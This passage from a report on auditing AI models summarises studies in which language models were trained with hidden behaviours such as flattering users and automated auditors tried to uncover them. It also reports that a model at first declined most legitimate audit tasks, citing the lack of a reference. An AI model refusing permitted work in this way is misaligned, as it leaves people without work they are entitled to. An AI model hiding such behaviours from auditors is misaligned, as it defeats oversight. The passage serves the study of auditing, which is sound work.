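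These studies tested queries under favourable conditions. The stroke models had 25 inputs and the simulated networks at most 20, while a news story has hundreds of words. The prompt in the stroke study also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written to search for those three kinds found the planted fault in all 24 models, so the result is weak evidence of how well an auditor would find an unfamiliar fault.

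Studies of language models have more mixed results. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) took 108 models that had each learned to misbehave on one task and, for each model, ranked 141 tasks by how suspicious they looked. A method based on outputs placed the right task in the top three for 66 models. Two methods that compared the models' internal states with those of the original model did so for 29 and 25. But the output method needed the original model and the probabilities of possible next words, which is more than most outside auditors have. When the auditor could also compare each model with properly trained versions, internal methods placed the right task in the top three every time, so the internal states did contain evidence of the misbehaviour.

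For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An automated investigator, run by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best query tool, which had another model write varied prompts. Tools that used the models' internals raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. The investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied, so a more skilful one might have gained more from the internals.

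These results weaken the claim that an audit without internal access is bound to miss serious faults. They don't weaken Casper and colleagues' argument that queries can't establish the absence of a fault, because every experiment tested whether the auditor could find a fault that was present.

Auditors seldom choose their level of access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have to rely on queries, while a developer's own staff may have full access, and competition is making companies more secretive. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors analyse the model on the developer's servers or premises but cannot copy it.

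### What the label is for

Suppose a website for football fans buys the same news classifier. Its editors want every story about a club filed under Sports, even one about its debts. For this website, the 30 stories that the news service counts as errors are classified correctly, and a club's name is a genuine cue. The inputs and outputs are the same for both customers, so no amount of testing could show for which customer the classifier is faulty.

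Even an auditor with full access to a network has to choose a reference to compare its predictions with. In their study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of some networks and asked it to find groups whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics, or to repair such a distortion. At first it declined 17 of 21 tasks, partly on the grounds that nobody can identify a distortion without a reference. Liu and Yang accept that this is mathematically correct. When they added an instruction to choose the most defensible reference, state it and continue, the model declined none of 24 tasks. In the news audit, the written rule for labels provides the reference.

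One network was trained on data that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate what happens when dying patients go home and nobody records the death. GPT-6 Astra found that the network gave this group unusually low risks. But the outputs would have been the same if these women really had been at lower risk. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would need to know how the hospital recorded deaths.

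Cen and Alur's framework leaves this choice to whoever sets the requirement. It describes a requirement as a function g of the classifier f, which complies if

g(f) ≤ 0

For the news classifier, g could be the rate at which it labels business stories about clubs as Sports, minus 10%. Somebody has to choose the group of stories, the correct label and the 10%.

The auditor should also decide before testing who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the repaired classifier is allowed to misfile at most 10% of stories, and it misfiles 12 of 100 new ones. If the auditor presumes that it complies, it passes, because overturning that presumption at the 5% significance level takes at least 16 errors. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, it fails, because the vendor would need 4 errors or fewer. From 5 to 15 errors, the verdict depends on the presumption. A larger sample would narrow that range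 but not eliminate it.

### Costs, caps and expectations

Separating the effects of cues that occur together can take many queries. Testing every combination of ten cues in 30 stories takes 30 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720 queries, or about eight and a half hours at one query a second. Twenty cues would take about 31 million queries, or about a year. An auditor should therefore use the logs to choose a few cues, and test combinations only where single edits don't explain the result.

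Vendors may also limit the rate or total number of queries. Cen and Alur think a cap may be appropriate, because someone with enough queries could in theory reconstruct the model. A vendor's terms of use may forbid automated testing or the publication of results, so an outside auditor should read them and ask for any permission needed before sending thousands of edited stories. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to some data and systems, but its audit rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, and probably wouldn't cover a small vendor of news classifiers.

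The auditor's expectations are harder to control. People who suspect club names will write tests about club names, and may never notice that the classifier also misfiles stories about theatres. They may also see faults where there are none. In the stroke study by Liu and Yang, 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted fault listed at least one problem, although the instructions allowed an empty list. Across all the models, 60% of the reported problems that could be checked by a program failed. Most of these described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable problems described something the program could not find in the model.

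These false leads are fairly easy to rule out, because the auditor can check each reported problem with new queries. It also helps if someone else chooses some of the test stories without knowing which cue is suspected. Repeated audits need a stricter threshold. A news service that tests an unchanged classifier every month at the 5% level, with fresh stories each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.
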